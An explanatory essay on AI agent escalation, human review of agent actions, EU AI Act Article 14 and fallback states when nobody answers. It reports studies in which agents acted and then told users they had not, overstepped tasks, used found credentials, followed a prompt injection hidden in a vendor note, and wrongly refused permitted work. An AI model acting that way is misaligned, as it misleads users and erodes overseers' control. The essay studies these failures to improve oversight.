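Some agents notice a problem and carry on anyway. In 45% of the Claude failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the model had written in its reasoning that it was stuck, and then submitted its work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar using 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single changed detail means it should refuse or ask. Across 17 models, agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should act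 and 59.1% when they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. When the agent could discover the changed detail only during the task, 74% of the failures came after it had already received that detail from a tool.

When an agent asks also matters. In one of these tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, and by then asking could no longer save the reservation. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then told the user they had not, which would leave the user with no reason to look for damage.

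The calculation implies that an agent should ask more readily when more is at stake, but the agents in these tests mostly did not. Liu and colleagues found that agents refused about as often when a task would change something (63.0%) as when it only required a report (62.0%). Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents vague instructions for maintaining software systems. The agents were only slightly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread to a shared or live system. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. They changed the wrong thing mainly because of vague references such as "the old one". These errors are probably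 much less common in everyday use, because the researchers made the instructions vague on purpose and switched off all confirmation prompts.

### Models that hold back too much

Models can also be too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) gave 30 model configurations written descriptions of 106 moments just before an agent acts, along with the available evidence. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of permitted acts and wrongly allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones. In one case, all 30 configurations held back an increase in a customer's credit limit that signed fairness checks had already cleared. The rates change to 41.1% and 0.36% when the majority view of three independent raters determines what is permitted.

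The models in this test only had to decide whether an action should go ahead, and the prompt listed grounds for asking, such as actions that are destructive, costly or sensitive. The agents in the other tests had to notice the problem themselves while working on a task. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes the same contrast in question answering. Models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but they rarely ask for clarification when simply asked the question.

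A developer could apply this by using a second model only to judge risky steps. Serdar and Mertayak note that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer such reviewers for their coding agents. At an error rate of 28.1%, 100 permitted acts would produce about 28 needless questions, which would take $140 worth of the manager's time on the shop's figures. Preventing one $10,000 mistake would pay for many such batches. However, the result comes from descriptions of cases, and a reviewer in a live system may see less of the evidence. Needless questions could also lead the manager to approve requests without reading them.

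An agent can also ask too many questions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models answered ambiguous questions in conversation with a simulated user. On one set of questions, a strategy centered on asking for clarification cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. The conversations more than doubled in length, and many of the models' questions were repetitive or irrelevant.

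### Harm in small steps

Like the 10% limit on legal risk, a trigger applied to one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over many actions. On the shop's figures, an action with a 0.04% chance of being impermissible has an expected cost of $4, so it isn't worth a $5 question. A hundred such actions have an expected cost of $400, but the agent wouldn't ask about any of them. A single question about the whole plan would cost far less, even if it took the manager ten times as long to answer. Similarly, an agent with a spending limit of $500 per purchase can make ten purchases of $450 without asking, unless the day's total is also limited.

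A running total works for money but not for steps that are harmless individually and harmful in combination. The shop's agent reads a log, opens an old file and connects to an address that the shop contacts every day. Each step looks routine, and the trouble appears only when the agent sends a password from that file to that address. To catch this, the trigger must depend on where the agent got the password as well as what it is about to do.

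Anyone who monitors agents from outside can have the same difficulty. Anthropic could examine its customers' tool calls only individually, not as parts of longer sequences. The finding that 0.8% of actions are irreversible therefore does not measure how often a series of reversible steps leads to a result that nobody can undo.

### Training that rewards finishing

If training rewards only finished tasks, a guess that might be right earns more on average than a question, which earns nothing. Trinh and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks on similar grounds, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked. *Knowing but Not Showing* similarly suggests that models stay silent about ambiguity because they learn not to mention it when doing so earns no reward.

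Models that get better at completing tasks do not reliably get better at holding back when they should. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from the same developers and found that the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting when they should but worse at holding back. Claude and Gemini models had improved at holding back by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, so developers can evidently address the problem.

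One way to teach an agent when to ask is to reward good questions. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. Ignoring the final reward, a question has a positive expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a real gap, since 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask. However, the evaluation used only 30 tasks of each kind. The sizes of the reward and penalty set the threshold for asking, so a developer who chooses them also decides how often users will have to answer questions.

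### How often coding agents stop in practice

Tests use tasks with hidden problems, so they do not measure how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic has published data on this from Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. One would expect this from an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that the data do not show that Claude stopped at the right moments.

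Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Newer users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Watching may be reasonable for edits that a programmer can undo, but it does not protect against an action as quick as the PocketOS deletion.

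Claude classified its own reasons for stopping in 500,000 completed turns, and most were about how to do the work. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. Requests for missing access matter most for the shop, because an agent without a password has to ask for one, and the manager then learns that the repair involves the supplier's server. The shop's agent has already found a password, so it can continue without asking the manager, who then has no chance to object.

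## What the human must be able to decide

If the shop's agent does stop at the password, it asks the manager. The manager's answer depends heavily on how the agent puts the question, and most approval prompts describe only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the user has no reason to refuse. Sending the file is forbidden because of the raw rows the agent put in it several steps earlier, but the prompt doesn't mention them.

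### A bad request and a better one

A request should state the exact act, what the agent is unsure about, the evidence, the alternatives, whether anyone could undo the act, and the deadline. In the shop, a bad request might read:

> Product feed offline. Run remote command to restore the product pages? Approve / Deny

Every word of this is true, and a manager who wants the pages back will approve it without learning that the command involves the supplier's server or a found password. A better request would be longer:

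> The product pages are blank because someone switched off the feed on the supplier's server. The supplier may have done this on purpose. I found a working password for that server in an old configuration file and could log in to switch the feed back on, but I have not done so. I can find no record of who issued the password or why, so using it may be unauthorised access. I could switch the feed off again afterwards, but I could not undo the login. You can (a) ask the supplier to restore the feed or to permit the login in writing, (b) send me the document in which the supplier gave us this password for this use, or (c) leave the pages blank with a notice. The shop opens at 9:00. If I have no answer by 8:30, I will put up the notice and will not log in.

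The second request offers the choices that the manager has the authority to make. It has no button for approving the login, because the shop cannot authorise access to the supplier's server.

It still relies on the agent's account of what it found, which may be wrong. In the design Hossain and colleagues propose, separate software records what the agent does, and the approval screen takes the file, the recipient and the history from that record. The screen also repeats the user's original restriction word for word. If the details of the act change after review, the software checks again, so approval for one act cannot carry over to another.

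### Authority, competence, time and the power to refuse

Even a good request doesn't help if it goes to someone who isn't authorized to make the decision. A night-shift assistant, for example, may be able to press "approve" but have no authority over how the shop deals with its supplier.

The reviewer also has to understand what the act would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) mentions a prompt to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of incidents with agents, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the software approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information to judge, however competent they were.

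A reviewer's power to refuse depends on having enough time, because refusing usually takes longer than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked a machine's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A reviewer who must justify each refusal in writing, but can approve with one click, is under the same pressure. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware, quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, describes employees who face a long queue with little explanation and "just click through".

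### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, will make some of these conditions compulsory for high-risk AI systems (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). These include some systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and some in products such as medical devices and machinery. Repairing a shop's web pages is not a high-risk use, so the article does not bind the shop, but it is still a useful checklist.

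Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider (usually the developer) can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

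Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each item is harder to achieve with an agent than with software that only gives advice.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | It may take different steps each time |
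| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Knowing about the bias may not remove it |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The meaning of an act may depend on many earlier steps |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Nobody can take back a payment or email as easily as a recommendation |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | It can do the damage in seconds, and stopping halfway may be unsafe |

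Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker independently missed 20% of false matches, both would miss only 4%, though a misleading photograph could easily fool both. The rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone's detention but EU or national law may treat a second check as disproportionate.

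Article 14 requires that humans be able to oversee the system, but not that they approve every act. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Neither article specifies how many cases one person can handle.

These duties do not apply yet. The amendment known as the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems in the listed areas from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

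There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's existing definitions cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026: a human in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk category, and linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by adding a human approval step or dividing the work among several agents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on how to meet the requirements will come later.

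A company that considers itself only a user may also have a provider's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a firm that creates an agent to sift job applications. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

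Article 14 relies on a well-placed human to notice when something is wrong. The evidence that humans do notice is better for experts judging advice in their own field than for people approving an agent's actions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of all assessments. The rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 also include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

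*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. When experts did something close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Automation bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on who is checking and why, which gives employers some control over it.

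Results for approval prompts are worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones.

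Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with none of their own code at risk. But the dangerous command was rare among routine ones, as it would be in real work, and such a steep decline is hard to explain by the setting alone.

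People were more willing to refuse in a shorter task studied by Yan (2026). *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. In a second group, a model handled eight safe actions and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven oversteps. That group blocked 53.9% of the oversteps, so the screening did not make people refuse them more often.

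A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. The comparison with this group is weaker because Yan later recruited extra participants for it alone instead of assigning them at random. Approval is also not always a mistake, since a principal is entitled to widen the agent's mandate and some participants may have liked the idea of the lounge.

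Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. A tool that makes checking easier can add to this confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants became more confident with an interface designed to help them find errors, especially when they were wrong.

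### What helps reviewers

Better information has the clearest benefit. Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
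| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the steps that supported it. Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain, because the margin of error for the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the last two screens worked equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each.

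Reviewers with the best screen still approved about one in four unsafe requests, and they saw far more unsafe requests than anyone would in ordinary work. The better request in the shop would make a wrong approval less likely, but a deployer should not rely on it where one mistake could be ruinous.

Making the fault visible should also help, since Dissanayake's participants readily caught visible failures. If the shop's software checked who owns each server and showed a red "belongs to another company" beside the address, the manager would not have to work this out from a log. Employers can test whether such changes work by planting a few known bad requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

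The approval rate alone is much less informative, because a careful reviewer will approve 99% of requests if 99% of them are fine. A rate that high may still indicate a rubber stamp, and Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make tells ITPro that it probably does. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them, which is more suggestive, and they seem to read those plans more closely.

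### A thousand agents and 167 reviewers

The shop has one agent and one manager. Suppose instead that a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which escalates 40 cases a day, and that a reviewer spends two minutes on each case:

1,000 × 40 × 2 minutes = 80,000 minutes ≈ 1,333 hours

At eight hours per shift, that is 167 reviewers a day, assuming that nobody takes a break and cases arrive evenly. If reviewers are busy for 80% of their shift, to leave some slack for rushes, the company needs 209. Without slack, a queue builds up at busy times, and agents with deadlines must fall back on whatever they do when nobody answers.

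If reviewers worked faster, the company would need fewer of them. At 16.3 seconds per case, the median for the plainest screen in Hossain's study, 23 reviewers would be enough, but people using that screen approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Even at two minutes per case, each reviewer would see 240 cases in a shift and pass the fiftieth after 100 minutes. If the company limited everyone to 50 cases a day to avoid the fatigue that Anthropic measured, it would need 800 reviewers.

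Most companies won't hire 800 people to watch 1,000 agents, so they will look for ways to review less. The table lists four ways, with invented but plausible figures.

| Response | Reviews per day | Reviewers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the number of triggers | 20,000 | 84 | A human's view of the cases that no longer qualify |
| Review four cases together in four minutes | 10,000 | 84 | Speed, and attention to each case |
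| Check 5% of cases after the act | 2,000 | 9 | The chance to prevent harm |
| Let software clear 90% of cases | 4,000 | 17 | The cases that the software wrongly clears |

Fewer escalation triggers make sense where asking a human is more trouble than the mistake it might prevent. The company should use past cases to decide which triggers to remove, because users may be reluctant to remove any themselves, as the popularity of "ask" in Yan's study suggests.

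A person can batch approvals by approving a whole plan instead of each step. People seem to examine plans more carefully than single steps, but a plan covers only what the agent expects. The shop's agent, for example, did not find the password until halfway through the repair.

Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests that companies write levels of oversight into their contracts with suppliers of agents. One level is reviewing a sample of the agents' acts afterwards. If 400 of the 40,000 acts were impermissible, a 5% sample would contain about 20 of them, enough to show that something is wrong with the agents. But the other 380 or so would go unnoticed, and all 400 would already have happened. Sampling therefore suits acts that are easy to reverse.

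Software that screens requests has the best results, and Claude Code now uses it by default for most individual users. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, software that tracked where an agent's data came from cut unsafe acts from 52 to 6 in 120 runs under attack. With this software, the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

The gain is less obvious when the software only decides which cases a human sees. Suppose again that 400 of the 40,000 acts are impermissible. Reviewers who see every case and approve 20% of the bad ones let 80 through. If software screens the cases first and catches 89% of the bad ones, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, it clears 44 bad acts and sends 356 to the reviewers, who approve 71 of them. In total, 115 bad acts get through. Screening saves 150 reviewers but lets more bad acts through, unless the remaining 17 reviewers cut their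 error rate to about 10%. They might pay closer attention, because about 9% of the cases they saw would be real problems instead of 1%. But each of them would still review about 235 cases a day, almost as many as before. The alternative is to let the software block the worst cases outright, as Claude Code's classifier can.

Screening software can also repeat the agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. It also cites findings that a checker with the same information as the agent adds little. The shop's screening software should therefore consult a source the agent did not, such as a list of the servers the shop owns. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

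### The reviewer as a place to put the blame

Critics charge that a nominal reviewer mostly serves to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers. The 167 reviewers fit this description quite well. Each has two minutes per case and mostly sees harmless ones. Their names are on every approval, so when one of them approves something disastrous, the company can point to a human who agreed to it.

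The usual reply is that people take more care when a decision has their name on it. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Hvizdalova tells ITPro. There is some evidence that accountability makes people more careful. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that affect automation bias.

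But accountability can only improve decisions that the person is able to make well. It might persuade a reviewer with the better request to telephone the supplier. Being more careful won't help a reviewer with the bad request, because the words "run remote command" do not reveal the problem. If the company also measures reviewers by how many cases they close, the pressure to work quickly will make them less careful about accuracy.

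The most important person to name is therefore whoever designed the process. Hvizdalova wants each workflow to have an owner with the power to change or suspend it, and Wilczek holds that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer with a vague prompt and a long queue neither understands the system nor can influence it. The manager who chose the prompt and the staffing level could have influenced the system, and had a duty to understand it.

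This does not excuse reviewers who had what they needed. If the shop's manager receives the better request, ignores the three options and tells the agent to log in anyway, the decision is plainly the manager's. A log that records only "approved by" and a name would make the two managers look the same, so the company has to keep the request exactly as the reviewer saw it and record how long the reviewer spent on it and how many cases came before it.

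## What the agent does when no one answers

In the better request to the shop's manager, the agent said it would put up a notice and not log in if no answer came by 8:30. Every escalation rule needs a plan like this, because the manager may be asleep, the connection may fail, or forty other requests may be ahead in the queue. If the developer has not chosen a fallback state, the agent may wait forever, ask again every minute, or crash with the job half done, without anyone having considered whether that is acceptable.

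Silence says almost nothing about whether the act is permissible. If the agent put the chance that the login was impermissible at 5% before it asked, it has no reason to change that figure an hour later. But asking is no longer an option, so the agent has to choose between acting and refraining. With the earlier symbols, acting has the lower expected cost if pL < (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p < B / (L + B)

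Using the shop's figures, this is 200 / 10,200, or about 2%. An agent that puts the risk at 1% should therefore ask, and log in if nobody answers, but if it puts the risk at 5% it should stay out.

A 2% limit is too precise for poorly calibrated estimates, so it is safer for the principal to decide in advance which actions the agent may take if no one answers. The principal should also set the deadline for a reply. Otherwise, an agent trying to finish its task could ask at 3 a.m. and wait only ten minutes.

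### Refuse, proceed, hold, undo or move

| Fallback | When it is right | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse after a time limit | Leaving the act undone costs little, or a wrong act would do serious or permanent harm | Useful work stays undone |
| Proceed after a time limit | The principal agreed beforehand that silence means yes, had the power to approve the act, and would lose more from delay than from a likely mistake | Nobody may have seen the request |
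| Hold | The present state is stable and an answer is likely soon | Waiting may become more expensive by the minute |
| Undo | The half-finished state is worse than the starting point, and the agent can reverse every step | The reversal may fail, as it did for the gym member whom Bird's agent removed from the waiting list |
| Move to a safer state | Continuing and standing still are both dangerous | The move carries risks of its own |

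An agent can also pass the question to someone else with authority, though this only works if that person is more likely to answer. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a human example, a US memorandum on approving equipment that stops hostile drones. Under the memorandum as announced, officials are to treat delay as an operational risk. If they do nothing for 30 days, whoever made the request notifies the office of the Secretary of War. The request is neither approved nor refused by default, which seems sensible when both a hasty approval and a long delay could get people killed.

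### Cars that cannot finish the trip

Engineers have worked out fallback states in most detail for cars. SAE International, an engineering association whose terms many regulators borrow, uses "minimal risk condition" to mean a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. Some risk remains, and the term covers a car stopped in a traffic lane as well as one on the hard shoulder.

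UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways with a driver in the seat. When the system encounters something it cannot handle, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, the car normally waits at least ten seconds from the signal before it starts bringing itself to a stop with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system still has to drive competently during the wait. California's Vehicle Code also requires a self-driving car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and the operator does not take control, but that clause does not specify where the car should stop.

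A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it sends its questions to staff elsewhere. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time over a data link, and if the link drops, the car loses its driver and has to stop by itself. In remote assistance, a person only supplies information or advice while the car's software keeps driving. If the assistant doesn't answer, the software could pull over or take another route instead of waiting in the road for a reply.

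### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to cross. This is a reasonable rule for doubtful cases, and the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally requested a confirmation check before crossing, and the power cut caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed responses added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze mid-ride, and videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

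Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait half an hour. A team with twice the capacity it normally needs can still fail, because one event puts every car in the same doubtful situation at once.

Waymo does not say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of traffic signals that lost power. That explanation favors the company, but it is plausible because police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home.

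During the outage, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began a software update that gives all its cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for firefighters and police.

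The software update mainly changes when a car asks a human for help. Cars that ask less often will create shorter queues, but they will also rely more on their own reading of a junction. Waymo describes no change to what a car does while it waits, and an earthquake or a flood may cause the next surge of requests. A fallback based on the length of the wait would cover those cases too. For example, a car that expected to wait more than 30 seconds for an answer might park before the junction, if there was room, instead of joining the queue.

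### Weapons that lose their link

An armed drone that loses contact with its operator cannot wait indefinitely for instructions, because its fuel is limited. The enemy may also have jammed the link, and if the drone then aborts its mission, jamming becomes an easy defence against it. But if it selects its own targets while out of contact, nobody can stop it when a civilian comes into view.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that reaches those limits and gets no answer must therefore end the attack.

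Within the limits, what a weapon does when no operator answers depends on its type. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes definitions under which a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed not to select and attack new targets if communications degraded or failed. The 2023 edition replaced that text, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same limit.

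An autonomous weapon can choose a target without a communications link. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human to always be in the loop, though US officials often say it does. The US directive on these weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander may be able to exercise before launch.

Two reports from 2026 describe drones in Ukraine that attacked without any link to an operator. The older of the two events is less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, the drones flew three to five kilometres to the front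 in about ten minutes, then searched a set area for anything Russian to attack. Nobody recorded the attack, but human-piloted drones later found a wrecked truck and several dead soldiers. Kokhanovskyy describes the test as a single experiment.

The second event is a Russian drone strike on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials and experts, who believe that an operator sent the drone to the gas station and left it to pick the final target, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby.

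| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones chose and killed Russian soldiers around mid-2024 | Kokhanovskyy's account, and what pilots saw afterwards | Claimed by one person. Kyiv has not confirmed it |
| The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three civilians | Press reports that name all three | Well documented |
| Russian drones of this type carry an Nvidia minicomputer | Reporters photographed the part in two other wrecks, and Nvidia identified it | Confirmed for those two drones |
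| The drone that killed the three had no antenna, and its group sent no radio signals | Statements by Ukrainian officials and experts | Claimed by one side in the war |
| Its software was choosing the target | The missing antenna, stored images of the terrain, and code listing types of target | Inferred by Ukrainian experts |

The Zaporizhzhia evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the 2024 test, but the last row needs care. A drone without an antenna might just be flying to a fixed point on a map. The target-recognition code suggests that this one was doing more, but the published account of that code comes from the Ukrainian side.

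In both cases, the designers had left out the link or planned to cut it, so nobody could have called the drone back if a bus had pulled into the gas station. Any fallback, such as disarming the warhead when something blocks the route, had to be in the software before launch, and none of these reports mentions one. Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, but its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, Meduza reports. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

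### Agents that work overnight

A software agent can usually wait more safely than a drone or a taxi can. If the shop's agent asks its question at two in the morning, it can spend the night on work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as checking the shop's own server and drafting the notice. It should not look for another way into the supplier's server, since that would raise the same question. It should also treat an automated reply as no reply. GPT-6 Astra sometimes failed to do this in AISI's tests.

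The permission system can block the fallback. To put up the notice, the agent has to edit a file, which requires the manager's approval under Claude Code's default settings. If the manager is asleep, the agent would have to wait for that approval before it could stop safely. The manager therefore has to allow the notice in advance and should test it once.

An approval can also expire before the agent uses it. Suppose the supplier permits the login in writing, but only before midnight, and a slow backup delays the agent until 12:20. The supplier may have chosen midnight because its own staff start work on the server then, so the agent should treat the approval as expired and ask again, even though it is only twenty minutes late. If an approval has no end date but the facts have changed since someone gave it, the agent should check whether it still applies.

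Half-finished transactions are harder, because stopping may leave things worse than either finishing or never starting. Say the manager tells the agent to pay the supplier's overdue bill, and the connection drops just after the agent sends the payment. The shop may pay twice if the agent sends it again, but the bill may remain unpaid if the agent gives up. Many payment services let the sender attach a unique key to each payment and ignore a second request with the same key, which makes trying again safe. Without such a key, the agent should wait until it can check the account.

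Databases have the same problem when a change involves several machines. In a standard method called two-phase commit, each database confirms that it can make the change, then waits for a final signal from a coordinator. If the coordinator fails before the signal arrives, the databases can neither finish nor cancel the change safely on their own. They keep the affected records locked, and other users have to wait. Engineers call this an "in-doubt" transaction.

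In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into short steps, each with a compensating step, such as cancelling a booking, to run if a later step failed. An agent can work this way if its developer writes the compensating steps before the agent starts. Some acts, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so the agent should leave those until it has every approval it needs.

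### Choosing the fallback for the shop

The manager and the agent can settle the fallback before the question goes out:

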